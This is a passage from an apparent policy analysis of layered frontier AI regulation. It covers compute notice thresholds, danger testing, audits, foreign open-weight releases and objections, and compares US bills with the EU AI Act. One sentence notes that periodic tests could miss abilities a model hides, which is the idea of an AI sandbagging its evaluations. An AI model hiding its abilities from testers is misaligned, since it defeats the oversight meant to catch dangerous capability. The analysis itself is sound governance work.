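An efficient laboratory with $800 million in AI revenue starts a run of 6 × 10^25 operations on 1 March 2027. On the 25,000 chips assumed earlier, the run passes 10^24 operations after about 28 hours and finishes in early May. Notice is due by 15 March, and the first danger tests take place in May, before other staff use the model. If the model reaches a danger level, safeguards apply at once and audits follow. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover this laboratory if it had no larger model, although the EU's presumption would. A later model with the same ability could escape the notice and testing duties if it needed less compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it will fall below 10^24 operations in about four years, or in two and a half years if it halves every five months, so the notice threshold needs to fall on a schedule too.

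A newcomer with no revenue plans to spend $1.5 billion on research in the next year and starts a run of 2 × 10^26. The run takes about 231 days, so the Office hears of it roughly seven months before it ends. If the tests show danger, the newcomer needs audits as well as safeguards, because planned spending counts. Under the Great American AI Act draft it would have no frontier duties, and under the FRONTIER Act it would stay in the lowest tier, since the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. ARI's blueprint would cover it, because the run alone costs about $280 million. A newcomer that planned to spend only $300 million would not need audits unless the Office designated it.

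The foreign open-weight release is the hardest case. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights without telling anyone. No layer stops the release. An American cloud company that wants to offer the model must first notify the Office and test it with its refusals removed. If that takes three weeks, commercial access starts three weeks late, with safeguards if necessary, but thousands of people may already have their own copies. The catch-all still bars the cloud company from serving a customer it knows is planning an attack, but it doesn't stop a criminal from running the model at home. The EU act covers foreign developers that put models on its market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows, but this model is below 10^25 operations, so the Commission would probably have to designate it.

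Suppose a company never releases the internal model but improves it every month. The model's true success rate on 500 hacking tasks starts at 30 per cent and rises by three points a month, and the danger level is 50 per cent. Quarterly tests would typically give scores of 30, 39 and 48 per cent. The third score, 240 tasks solved, is too close to 50 per cent to show that the model is below the danger level, so safeguards apply after six months, about three weeks before the true rate reaches 50 per cent. If uncertain results were decided in the developer's favor, the safeguards would probably apply three months later. Testing could still miss improvements made between tests, abilities the model hides and abilities the Office has not listed. ARI's quarterly reports on automated research would show some of those changes sooner.

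### Objections

Five layers are harder to follow than one number, and each needs guidance, staff and court time. But layering spares most developers the expensive duties. Suppose 300 developers a year give notice. At the test prices assumed earlier, screening them all, fully testing 40 and auditing ten at $2 million each would cost about $42 million. Applying every duty to all 300 would cost about $750 million. The Office would have to allow such screening, and it would miss some dangerous models.

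Many startups would have to give notice at 10^24. Representative Scott Franklin praises the FRONTIER Act, which he co-sponsors, for focusing on only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful systems, according to Capitol Releases. The clause exempts small companies from the audits, but they would still have to file the notice form. A startup whose model reaches a danger level would also need safeguards, which could be expensive. Requiring them seems right if the danger is real. A more reasonable fear is that later legislators will add duties to the bottom tier because the list of companies already exists. The statute could cap what the Office may require of that tier, though a future legislature could remove the cap.

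Designation and warning letters could also turn into licensing. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* uses that word for the government's handling of Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, and asks for a clearly defined procedure instead. Under the clause, designation adds duties but doesn't require permission to release a model, and a letter lapses unless a court extends it. The FRONTIER Act gives stronger protection by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But that protection doesn't cover models below 10^26 operations. Officials could still try to restrict a smaller model with an export control letter, so its developer would have fewer safeguards than a giant company.

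Finally, the layers can all fail together. If each of three layers misses 30 per cent of dangerous developers for unrelated reasons, only about 3 per cent escape all three. If half of each layer's misses come from the same cause, such as a developer that hides its work, about 15 per cent escape. A fourth layer that also relied on the developer's honesty would barely help. Reports from other people, such as cloud providers, employees and victims, would help more. The EU has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and any of these channels could alert officials to a model its developer never reported.
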